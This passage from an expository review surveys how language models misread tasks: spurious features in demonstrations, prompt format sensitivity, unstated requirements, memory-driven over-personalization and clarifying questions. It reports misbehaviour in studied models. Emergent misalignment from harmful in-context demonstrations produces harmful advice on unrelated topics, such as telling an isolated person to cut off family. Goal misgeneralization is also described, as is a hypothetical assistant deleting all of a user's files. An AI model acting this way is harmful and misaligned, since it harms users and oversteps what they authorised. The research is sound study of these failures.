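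A one-word answer also forces the model to choose one task. If it must label a positive restaurant review 0 or 1, it cannot satisfy both a user who cares about sentiment and one who cares about topic. Longer answers can combine tasks, as when a list of ten tennis articles includes both match reports and serving lessons, or an essay covers two interpretations of its title. Forced-choice experiments cannot show whether a model would combine tasks this way, or whether users would be happy with the result.

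Feature bias would be even harder to measure in open-ended requests, because researchers would first have to think of which features to check. Si and colleagues chose theirs by hand and suggest that future work could discover them automatically, for instance by grouping similar texts. Researchers could send a model the bare request for tennis articles a thousand times and count the match reports and serving lessons, but they would not learn from that count that the model consistently left out women's tennis unless they had thought to check for it.

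## Errors from incidental features of prompts and examples

In ordinary use, prompts can accidentally contain the kind of rival features that researchers add deliberately in experiments on feature bias. A user's examples may all share a property that the user never noticed, and this can change what a model does, as can a prompt layout that is irrelevant to the task. These errors can be hard to spot because the model often still performs competently, but on a slightly different task.

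### A pattern common to all the demonstrations

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$. The prompt began with an instruction describing a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". The system asks for the values of any unknowns, then gives the result. Ten sample dialogues followed, in which every expression had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked two questions before it answered.

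The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns. For each number of unknowns, they randomly generated 100 prompts and measured the average probability that Gopher would continue with a question or an answer. It handled one and three unknowns correctly, although the dialogues contained only expressions with two. With no unknowns, it still produced a question about a value. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the answer 8.

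At least three rules fit the ten dialogues, and they differ in how many questions the computer should ask:

| Rule | 0 unknowns | 1 unknown | 2 unknowns | 3 unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ask for each unknown, but always ask something | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gopher's typical behaviour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

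Gopher had learned to ask for unknowns and to always ask a question before answering. It had not simply copied the number of questions, or it would have asked two every time. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities but pursues an unintended goal that worked equally well in the cases it learned from. They designed this example to produce the error, so it doesn't indicate how often such errors happen in practice.

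The intended rule and Gopher's rule both predict the ten dialogues perfectly, but the instruction resolves this ambiguity because it covers expressions without unknowns. Since the dialogues favour neither rule, even a vague instruction should have led an ideal learner to the intended one.

Shah and colleagues did not establish why Gopher failed to. One likely reason is that it had no instruction tuning. Instructions barely helped the base model in Si and colleagues' experiments either. The layout of the prompt also encouraged a question. In all ten dialogues, the line after the expression began with "What's", and a model trained to continue text is likely to begin the next such line the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gives some support for this explanation. Demonstrations with worked maths problems made a model more likely to write out its reasoning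 in the same style, but most of that increase disappeared when the researchers masked a marker that recurred in the demonstrations.

#### Instructions and patterns in newer models

Instruction tuning has not removed the problem. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026), Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can switch from following an instruction to following a pattern after repeated demonstrations that contradict the instruction. Scores on standard capability benchmarks were poor predictors of which models would switch.

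Goworek and Dubossarsky showed that a single sentence can make a model stop following an instruction. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59%. But when an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, the model went back to preferring the normal word ("mouse"). Without the instruction, such sentences had almost no effect. The model may have taken the added sentence as a sign that the redefinition no longer applied, which would be somewhat reasonable, since the sentence used "mouse" in its usual sense.

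*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports similar evidence from the OLMo 3 models, which date from 2025, a year after Qwen2.5. It describes eight simple tasks in which the demonstrations' answers were all the same or formed a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, while the correct answer to the test question broke the pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy on a letter-counting task stayed near zero throughout its general training. The 32-billion-parameter model did the actual task more often, but it could suddenly lose this ability during training. These tests concern general training, so they do not show how the finished chat models behave.

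Larger models do not always make fewer of these errors. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning entry, the model had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, based on its expected value. In the examples, the good bets had all paid off and the bad ones had all lost, so judging by the outcome gave the same answers. The final question described a bet whose outcome did not match its expected value. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the contest's eleven winning tasks improved again in sufficiently large models.

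### The length of the demonstrations

Few users think about length when they choose their examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models use length as a shortcut. They used seven two-label datasets for tasks such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases or whether one follows from the other. For each prompt, they took the eight shortest inputs with one label and the eight longest with the other. All 16 demonstrations were correctly labelled, but a rule based on length fit them as well as the intended rule did.

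To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers divided new inputs into six groups by length and measured accuracy separately for each label. If long inputs are simply harder, accuracy should fall with length for both labels. If a model has learned that short inputs get label A and long ones get label B, it should get worse at recognising A as inputs get longer and better at recognising B. The five models they tested showed a pattern like this, doing worse on inputs whose length did not match the demonstrations with the same label.

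The bias generally appeared with about eight demonstrations and tended to grow as the researchers added more, up to 32. One would expect this growth if every added example also fits the length rule. OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters all showed some bias, and size made no consistent difference.

Schoch and Ji call their choice of the longest and shortest inputs a worst case. A user who picks examples without regard to length would rarely end up with two such distinct groups. But when Schoch and Ji drew the demonstrations from a wider range of lengths, models still learned a length bias, though a weaker one. On HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to produce the bias. Differences that small could easily arise by chance in a handful of examples.

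By contrast, the models that Si and colleagues tested almost always followed sentiment when length was the rival feature. Task difficulty could explain the difference. Schoch and Ji's clearest results come from HANS and a paraphrase dataset, both designed to be hard for models. A model may use length when it cannot reliably tell whether two sentences mean the same thing, but it has little need to when it can easily tell whether a review is positive.

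A model's sensitivity to length can also be useful. The researchers trained Llama 3 on 200 examples with a length bias and then gave it 16 demonstrations with reversed or random lengths. These demonstrations could counter the bias without further training.

These experiments tested no model newer than Llama 3 8B, from 2024, or larger than 8 billion parameters, so they do not show whether models from 2025 or 2026 have the same weakness. Models from 2025 do rely on other irrelevant features. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models predicted grades from data that included spurious features. Without examples, all the Claude models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 made worse predictions when they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. The researchers suggest that the models turned to the wrong features as they reasoned. Adding a few examples to the prompt solved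 the problem for every model, presumably because the examples showed which features mattered.

### The format of the prompt

Models can also respond to features that have no connection with the labels. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, keeping the instruction, the examples and the order of the examples the same. A typical prompt in their tests has fields such as "Passage" and "Answer". They counted two formats as equivalent if they had the same fields in the same order and differed only in punctuation, spacing, capitalization or numbering style.

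For each of 53 classification tasks, they tried ten random formats and calculated the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across their models and numbers of examples. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Larger models, instruction tuning and additional examples did not eliminate the problem.

A single change could have a large effect. In a task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would have scored about 25% if the labels were equally common, so with the colons the model was probably favouring particular wrong labels. In another task, changing the field names from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71%. Such effects were hard to predict, and a format that worked well for one model often did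 not work well for another.

#### Why this is not task ambiguity

Someone who writes "passage:" wants the same labels as someone who writes "passage", so the colon doesn't change which tasks the user might mean. A clarifying question would not help, because the user would give the same answer in both cases. An error caused by the colon comes from how the model processes the prompt, and the usual remedy is to try other formats or another model.

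Task ambiguity and sensitivity to format can look the same because in both, a small change to the prompt changes the output. A useful test is whether a careful person would respond differently to the two versions. Adding a match report to a list of liked articles could reasonably change a person's idea of what the reader wants, but adding a colon could not.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examined a standard prompt for maths problems that told models to format their reply strictly as a box containing the word ANSWER. Some models returned exactly that, instead of replacing ANSWER with the number. This is a borderline case because the reply fits the literal instruction, though nobody who writes such a prompt wants it. The researchers compared six wordings on six models, and a version with one worked example was the most accurate for four of the models.

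#### How much is due to scoring

Later work attributes a good part of the measured sensitivity to the way researchers score answers. Two common methods are strict about form. In exact matching, a program looks for the expected answer in the model's text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, points out that this often requires a rigid format, such as a fixed phrase before the answer. In log-likelihood scoring, the model does not write anything. The researchers calculate how probable it finds each option $a_i$ after the question $q$, and count the most probable one as its answer:

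$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \, \log P(a_i \mid q).$$

Researchers sometimes adjust this score for length. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) explains that the score depends on the exact words of each option, so two phrasings of the same answer can receive different scores. A model that would naturally begin with "The correct option is" may also give little probability to a bare letter.

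Sclar and colleagues' results already depended somewhat on the scoring method. About 24% of small format changes altered accuracy by at least five points when they scored by exact matching at the start of the reply, but only 11% did when they ranked the options by probability. They used exact matching for GPT-3.5 because they had no access to its full probabilities, and found a spread in accuracy of up to 56 points, with a median of 6.4. Some of the replies marked wrong may have been correct answers in an unexpected form.

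Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this directly. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates and scored the answers both conventionally and with another language model as a judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 scores with such a small deviation cannot be that far apart, so this is presumably a misprint for 1.7.)

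The researchers also checked whether the templates changed the ranking of the models. In the table, a rank agreement of 1 means that the models ranked in the same order with every template. The last column gives the share of questions that one model got right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. For this column, people judged the model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank agreement, conventional scoring | Rank agreement, model judge | Same result with all templates |
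|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH result is good evidence for the researchers' explanation. MATH's conventional scoring program recognises different ways of writing the same mathematical expression, and it produced rankings as stable as the judge's. Model judges can have biases, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) notes, but here their verdicts closely matched people's.

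Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. This seems right for average accuracy, but less so for individual answers. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly varied with the template for almost half of the questions. On MATH, the same was true of GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, for about a third. The averages stayed stable because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but that doesn't help a user who asks a question only once. These changes need not mean that particular templates mislead the model. If it had an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly with each template, it would still fail at least once in 12 attempts 46% of the time.

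The study also does not rerun the original experiment. Its models are newer and instruction-tuned, and most of the variation in its templates comes from GPT-4o's paraphrases, whereas Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as colons and capitals. So the study doesn't show how much of the 76-point spread on LLaMA-2-13B came from scoring. The study's two models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had standard deviations of at most 2 points on ARC-Challenge, which suggests that formatting now affects average accuracy much less, at least for short questions.

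When a prompt lists many requirements, no format seems to get models to follow all of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, presented in four formats. By 80 rules, the share of essays that obeyed every rule had fallen to zero for all five models in every format.

### How far a trait extends

Demonstrations can also leave open how widely a behaviour should apply. If a prompt contains eight answers that give reckless financial advice, the task could be to give reckless advice about money or about everything. The model's answers to questions on other subjects would show which task it is following.

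Researchers first observed this kind of spread, which they call emergent misalignment, in models that gave harmful answers in other areas after further training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that examples in a prompt can produce it too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and that they found it became stronger when the prompt told the model to prioritise the context.

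The size principle predicts the opposite, since it favours the narrow task when all eight examples concern money. Models that generalize more broadly may be learning something like a character or a style instead of a rule about particular questions, although neither study establishes this.

#### Demonstrations and documents

Liu and colleagues examined how the effect depends on the way a prompt presents the bad advice. They presented eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, in the same words, either as earlier replies by the assistant or as excerpts from documents. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, most on other subjects, and repeated the test with ten separate sets of eight answers. A second model judged whether each reply was coherent and whether it was misaligned.

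When the finance answers appeared as demonstrations, 30.6% of the replies were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when they appeared as documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The results were nearly the same after the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine, illegality or acute personal crises; for finance, the figures were 28.6% and 1.1%. In one example, the model advised a person who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. Two people checked 320 replies without knowing which version had produced each one, and found the same gap.

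Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, so the researchers ran another experiment to isolate the effect of asking the model to continue in the same manner. They put all the advice in documents and added this instruction to only some of the prompts. They also compared harmful advice with safe advice of the same length. The table shows the percentage of misaligned replies to the unrelated questions.

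| Advice in the prompt | Request to continue in the same manner | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | no | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful | yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Safe | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Harmful text alone and the request alone each had almost no effect. Question-and-answer formatting was not enough either, since there were no misaligned replies when the researchers kept the format but labelled the answers as negative examples.

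A demonstration indicates how the model should behave, while a document only supplies information, and a person would treat them differently too. The framing is therefore relevant, unlike a colon. The error is that the model extends the behaviour too far. Even this is debatable for the prompts that included an explicit request for the same manner, since a model that adopts it on every subject is arguably following instructions. The original demonstrations contained no such request, so they are better evidence of misgeneralisation.

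A message from the system's operator can prevent the effect. When the researchers added one that labelled the harmful text as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned replies fell from between 40% and 56% to zero in all four combinations of attack and subject they tested, with 105 replies per combination. Operator messages also take priority over the user's text, so the label may not be the only cause. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

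#### Which models are affected

Models of 2026 misgeneralise in this way, but to very different degrees. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies to 10.9% of questions after the finance demonstrations and to none after the documents. The source of the advice also affected Grok more than Gemini. When asked to continue, Grok gave misaligned replies 35% of the time if the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but 1% of the time if the same advice came from an external tool. For Gemini, the figures were 52% and 45%.

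GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect in a short screening test with 32 replies per condition. Zero out of 32 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, close to the rate for Grok. In larger tests, several older open-weight models also showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples in some cases. These models mostly refused to continue the pattern or became incoherent.

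Adding examples had strengthened the length bias in smaller models, but it did not strengthen the effect in Gemini. With two to eight examples from one financial set, about 40% of Gemini's coherent replies were misaligned, compared with only 8% with 64 examples. Refusals became more common as the prompts grew longer, so the additional examples may have made the harmful pattern easier for the model to detect. But the longer prompts also contained different examples, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content.

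## What models assume when a requirement is not stated

A prompt can also go wrong because it omits something. The developer of the travel assistant described earlier never specified whether it should warn about bad weather, so the model relies on a default. *What Prompts Don't Say* measured how often such defaults match what developers want. It used 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code.

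### How often models meet unstated requirements

The researchers took some requirements from prompts published online and got others by asking GPT-4o to imagine how an application might fail or to look for faults in the answers of smaller models. Three people per task then marked the requirements they considered important, and a requirement was kept if at least one of them marked it. The list therefore includes some that many developers would not care about, such as a section of safety advice for solo travellers in every travel answer.

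Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts. Three models (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini) answered 100 test inputs per task, and a short program or another language model checked the answers against each requirement. On a sample, the language-model checks matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

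A model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if it met it on at least 98% of the inputs.

| Unstated requirements | Share that models guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Concerning format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Format requirements include opening with a summary and avoiding special characters. Only five of the 60 requirements concern format, so the 70.7% figure is rough. The researchers suggest that models do well on these requirements because most users want similar formatting and developers have trained models to produce it.

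Conditional requirements apply only to some inputs. For instance, a reminder about visas makes sense only for a trip abroad. The models did badly on these requirements even though the checks passed any answer to which the requirement did not apply. Developers seem to overlook them too, since only about one in seven of the requirements from existing prompts was conditional, compared with 40% of the whole list. Much of what those prompts specified was unnecessary because the models would have done it anyway.

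The 98% threshold is strict enough that an assistant that passed the visa check on 95 of 100 trips would not meet it. Leaving out a requirement lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

The reasoning model, o3-mini, guessed 44.7% of the unstated requirements, modestly more than Llama, which guessed about 37%. All three models are old by now, and newer ones probably guess more.

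### Defaults that change

A model that meets an unstated requirement under one prompt may not meet it under another. Accuracy varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when a requirement was unstated as when it was stated. Some of that variation could come from conflicts between requirements, but when the researchers controlled for these, the contrast became much larger, with a standard deviation of 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. If a developer adds a rule about tone to a prompt, the assistant could therefore stop giving a weather warning that it used to give.

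The researchers also compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left accuracy roughly the same or improved it. However, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Developers are unlikely to notice such a change quickly because they tend to test for the requirements they wrote down.

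Companies still change defaults this way. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that reduced its use of bullet points and made overly long answers less common. Many users presumably welcomed the update, but it also reached developers who build on the model. If their products depended on bullet points they hadn't asked for, those products may have changed suddenly.

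### Why a longer prompt is only a partial remedy

Stating every requirement in a prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. In a test that varied the number of stated requirements from 1 to 19, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one stated. With 19, average accuracy on the stated requirements fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

At 85% accuracy, a typical answer meets about 16 of the 19 requirements. But if the failures were independent, only about one answer in 20 would meet them all. Failures were also very uneven. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 81.3% on using analogies and examples, and Llama's fell by 63.9% on mentioning whether transport is available.

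A few requirements conflict, such as making a product description easy to skim while avoiding Markdown, the usual markup for headings and lists. Many other cases involve no obvious conflict, and the researchers attribute these to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. The essay-writing experiment in *Prompt Design at Scale*, described in the previous section, found the same problem with longer lists of rules.

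GPT-4o lost about 14 points as the number of stated requirements rose from 1 to 19. If the decline was steady, each addition lowered the score on every other requirement by about 0.8 points, so the nineteenth lowered the other eighteen scores by a total of about 14 points. By this rough estimate, adding a requirement is worthwhile if the model would otherwise miss it half the time, but not if the model meets it by default.

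The calculation gives all requirements equal weight, although some matter more than others. For example, a developer would want to prevent a travel assistant from suggesting dangerous activities even if it rarely did so.

#### Choosing what to state

*What Prompts Don't Say* automates this choice with an optimiser that decides which requirements to include. Each requirement has a switch $r_i$, which is 1 if the prompt states it and 0 if it doesn't. The optimiser looks for the combination

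$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{0,1\}^n} f(r),$$

where $f(r)$ is the average accuracy on all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. A requirement that the model meets by default therefore counts in full without taking up space. With 20 requirements there are about a million combinations, and the optimiser had a budget of nine. It uses a standard search method that estimates from earlier trials which settings go with high scores, then tries combinations that look promising.

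The researchers started from prompts with 19 requirements and compared this method with three that rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's tool rewrites the prompt once without running it. COPRO, from the DSPy programming toolkit, tries several versions and keeps those that a language model rates highly. The third method is the researchers' own variant of COPRO, which uses the separate check for each requirement instead of a general rating. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent and the average prompt length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

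| Prompt | Code | Travel | Products | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 315 |
| OpenAI's tool | 77.4 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4 | 78.5 | 86.8 | 264 |
| COPRO with separate checks | 84.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 | 279 |
| Selected requirements | 77.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 168 |

Selecting requirements raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points and cut prompt length almost in half, but about three-quarters of the gain came from product descriptions. COPRO with separate checks raised average accuracy more, by 5.8 points. It put the requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped some. OpenAI's tool nearly tripled prompt length with very little benefit.

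The selecting optimiser dropped about half of the requirements, including 77% of those about format. The prompt then depends on the model's defaults, which the same study found to be less stable. A developer who uses this optimiser would have to keep testing the dropped requirements and rerun the search for each new model, as the researchers recommend. The method also needs a list of requirements and a reliable check for each, so it cannot help with a requirement nobody has thought of.

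### Defaults learned from average preferences

Many defaults come from training on human preferences. Usually, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the goal as aligning a model's answers with the preferences of the population as a whole. If the user wants what most people want, the model's most likely answers are acceptable and the user doesn't need to write a long prompt. If not, the model may answer wrongly even though the training worked as intended. More training of the same kind could make the results worse for this user by making the answers they don't want even more likely.

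In the fictional group of 100 tennis readers, a recommender that had learned only the most common preference, for professional news, would fail the same 40 people every day. Those readers could correct it, but only if they realised it had made an assumption. Kobalczyk and colleagues warn that such assumptions may be especially harmful in medical diagnosis and treatment.

Average preferences can also be wrong for a typical user in an unusual situation, which may partly explain the poor results for conditional requirements. Most travel questions don't call for a visa reminder, so a model that has learned what a good travel answer usually contains may leave it out even when the traveller needs it.

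### Defaults set by written rules

Model developers also choose some defaults deliberately and write them down. OpenAI publishes its choices in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defines defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the developer has specified a preference.

The Spec gives each default a level of authority, which determines how easily a user can change it. Tone and style are at the lowest level, called guidelines, and a model may adjust them without an explicit request. If a user writes casually, for example, the model can reply casually. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override them.

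The Spec limits what a model should infer from an ambiguous request. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of their business plan in a way that suggests they want praise. A model that only tried to satisfy the most probable preference might praise the plan. Under the Spec, the model should assess the plan objectively unless the user clearly asks for something else.

OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to the model's judgment when a request lacks details. It includes a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists this rule as a guideline, so a developer could turn the questions off, and a sign that the user is in a hurry might be enough reason to skip them.

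The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate. On this approach, the number of possible interpretations matters less than the consequences of choosing the wrong one. Sorting the files into folders would also be a guess, but the user could easily undo it.

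Two principles that OpenAI added in September 2025 follow similar reasoning. Assistants that take actions should stay within a scope agreed with the user and prefer reversible steps. But the agreement can be implicit, so the assistant may still have to guess what the user has agreed to.

OpenAI says written rules are partly meant to reduce how much behaviour varies across similar prompts, which is the kind of instability *What Prompts Don't Say* measured. It also argues that more intelligent models will still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values, even if it is enough to solve a maths problem. But a general document cannot list every visa reminder or weather warning, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead.

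### Remembered interests applied too widely

Many assistants now store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. This can save users from repeating their requirements, but assistants often store a fact without recording when it applies. If an assistant has recorded that someone enjoys tennis, it still has to decide whether to use that fact when planning a holiday, suggesting presents for their sister or explaining compound interest.

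Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested the simplest case, in which the question has nothing to do with the user's interests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for avoiding unnecessary personal references. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, since it had no personal details to mention. It scored 77.6 with a simple system that retrieves stored text, and between 38 and 48 with three more elaborate memory systems.

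The memory systems caused part of the problem by retrieving entries even when none were relevant. The models then gave those entries too much weight. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, the models attended more than twice as much to the retrieved memories as to the question. Filtering or compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often reduced useful personalization.

Other preferences seem relevant to a request but should not affect the answer. A user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to help them sleep, and an assistant that applies the preference will recommend the wrong tracks. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) used this example in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, where they asked models whether to ignore a preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. When the correct choice was to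 ignore it, people were right 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%.

Random guessing among three options would score 33%, so three of the four models were worse than chance. They tended strongly to use whatever preference they saw, despite instructions to judge whether it applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model did worst, which does not fit that pattern.

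#### The same preference in two situations

Even a preference that clearly concerns the subject may not apply on a particular occasion. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) paired cases with the same preference and request but different circumstances, so that following the preference made sense in only one of them. They built 1,227 pairs from 45 preferences and tested eight models from 2026. The models chose from four replies in one version of the test and wrote their own answers in the other. The table shows the percentage of pairs.

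| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
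| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Most of the models could often tell the two situations in a pair apart when choosing between replies, but they rarely did so when writing their own. In one pair, a user who drinks only single-origin, hand-poured coffee asks what to buy at a market. In the second situation, the user's wristband has only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

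Lu and colleagues count this as a failure because the answer goes outside the limits the user described. That is debatable, because someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might prefer to wait. The two columns for written answers also leave out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if they have company. Some users might have been happy with those answers. Leaving them out, along with invalid outputs, removed between 6% and 18% of the pairs. But the models used the preference in both situations so often that these scoring choices are unlikely to account for the whole result.

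The researchers suggest that models may treat a remembered preference as a requirement and try to satisfy it before considering whether it applies. The list of replies may have helped because it made setting the preference aside an explicit option. A relevance filter would not solve the problem, because a classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs.

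#### Attempts to limit the effect

A stricter prompt helps somewhat. Lu and colleagues told the models that a preference can be true without being applicable. The share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers then fell from 71.0% to 54.0%, and the share with two suitable answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. But when choosing from the list, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

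Feng and colleagues tried having the model reason about why the user phrased the request as they did. Given a request $q$ and stored preferences $m$, their method ranks each possible intention $i$ using

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m).$$

The probability that a user has a particular intention depends on how likely they would be to use these words if they had it, and on how likely they are to have it given their preferences. Someone who wanted their usual energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the wording counts against applying the preference. The model cannot calculate these probabilities directly, so it compares the actual wording with how a user with each intention would have phrased the request.

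On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the model judged 83% of individual preferences correctly with this method, 55% with an ordinary prompt, and 24% with a prompt that only reminded it to consider whether each preference applied. On the researchers' own benchmark, where a request could come with up to eight stored preferences, the method raised the share of cases in which the model judged all of them correctly from about 1% to 24%.

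Most of these tests used invented users, whose preferences are tidier than those of real users. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses anonymized records of what real people engaged with, and it tests for excessive personalization as well as recommendation. These records are also ambiguous, since someone may have opened a tennis article because they enjoy the sport or because their sister was playing.

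## Choosing questions that separate the candidate tasks

Defaults and remembered interests only help a model guess what a user wants. The model can also ask the user. Like a demonstration, a question helps only if the candidate tasks would lead to different answers.

### Choosing examples for a user to label

In active learning, a model chooses which examples a person should label. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on four datasets of photographs and product reviews. They trained a model on a few labelled examples. From a pool of unlabelled examples, the model then picked those it was least confident about, where even the most probable label had a low probability. The researchers labelled these correctly, retrained the model and repeated the process.

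The Waterbirds dataset has photographs of land birds and water birds edited onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matches the background in 95% of the training photographs, so only about one random photograph in twenty helps show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. The model picked mismatched photographs much more often than chance. It matched random selection's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels, and its own final accuracy was 11 points higher. On the other datasets, random selection needed only 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as the model.

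Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own examples, and some did worse. Bird type and background were much easier to tell apart in the internal representations of pretrained models. This may explain the difference, since a model that has not learned to distinguish birds from backgrounds can hardly identify an image where the two don't match, such as a duck in a forest.

Low confidence can have other causes, though. A model may be unsure about a photograph because the image is blurred, and the correct label would then reveal little about the task. The method also needs a pool that contains some identifying examples, and a user with a new request rarely has such a pool.

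### Letting the model write the questions

Li and colleagues avoided using a pool by having a language model write the questions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GATE uses the objective described earlier, which trades off the user's effort against how far the resulting model departs from the user's judgments. In their experiments, they fixed the effort by giving each participant five minutes, then measured how well GPT-4 predicted that participant's judgments of new cases.

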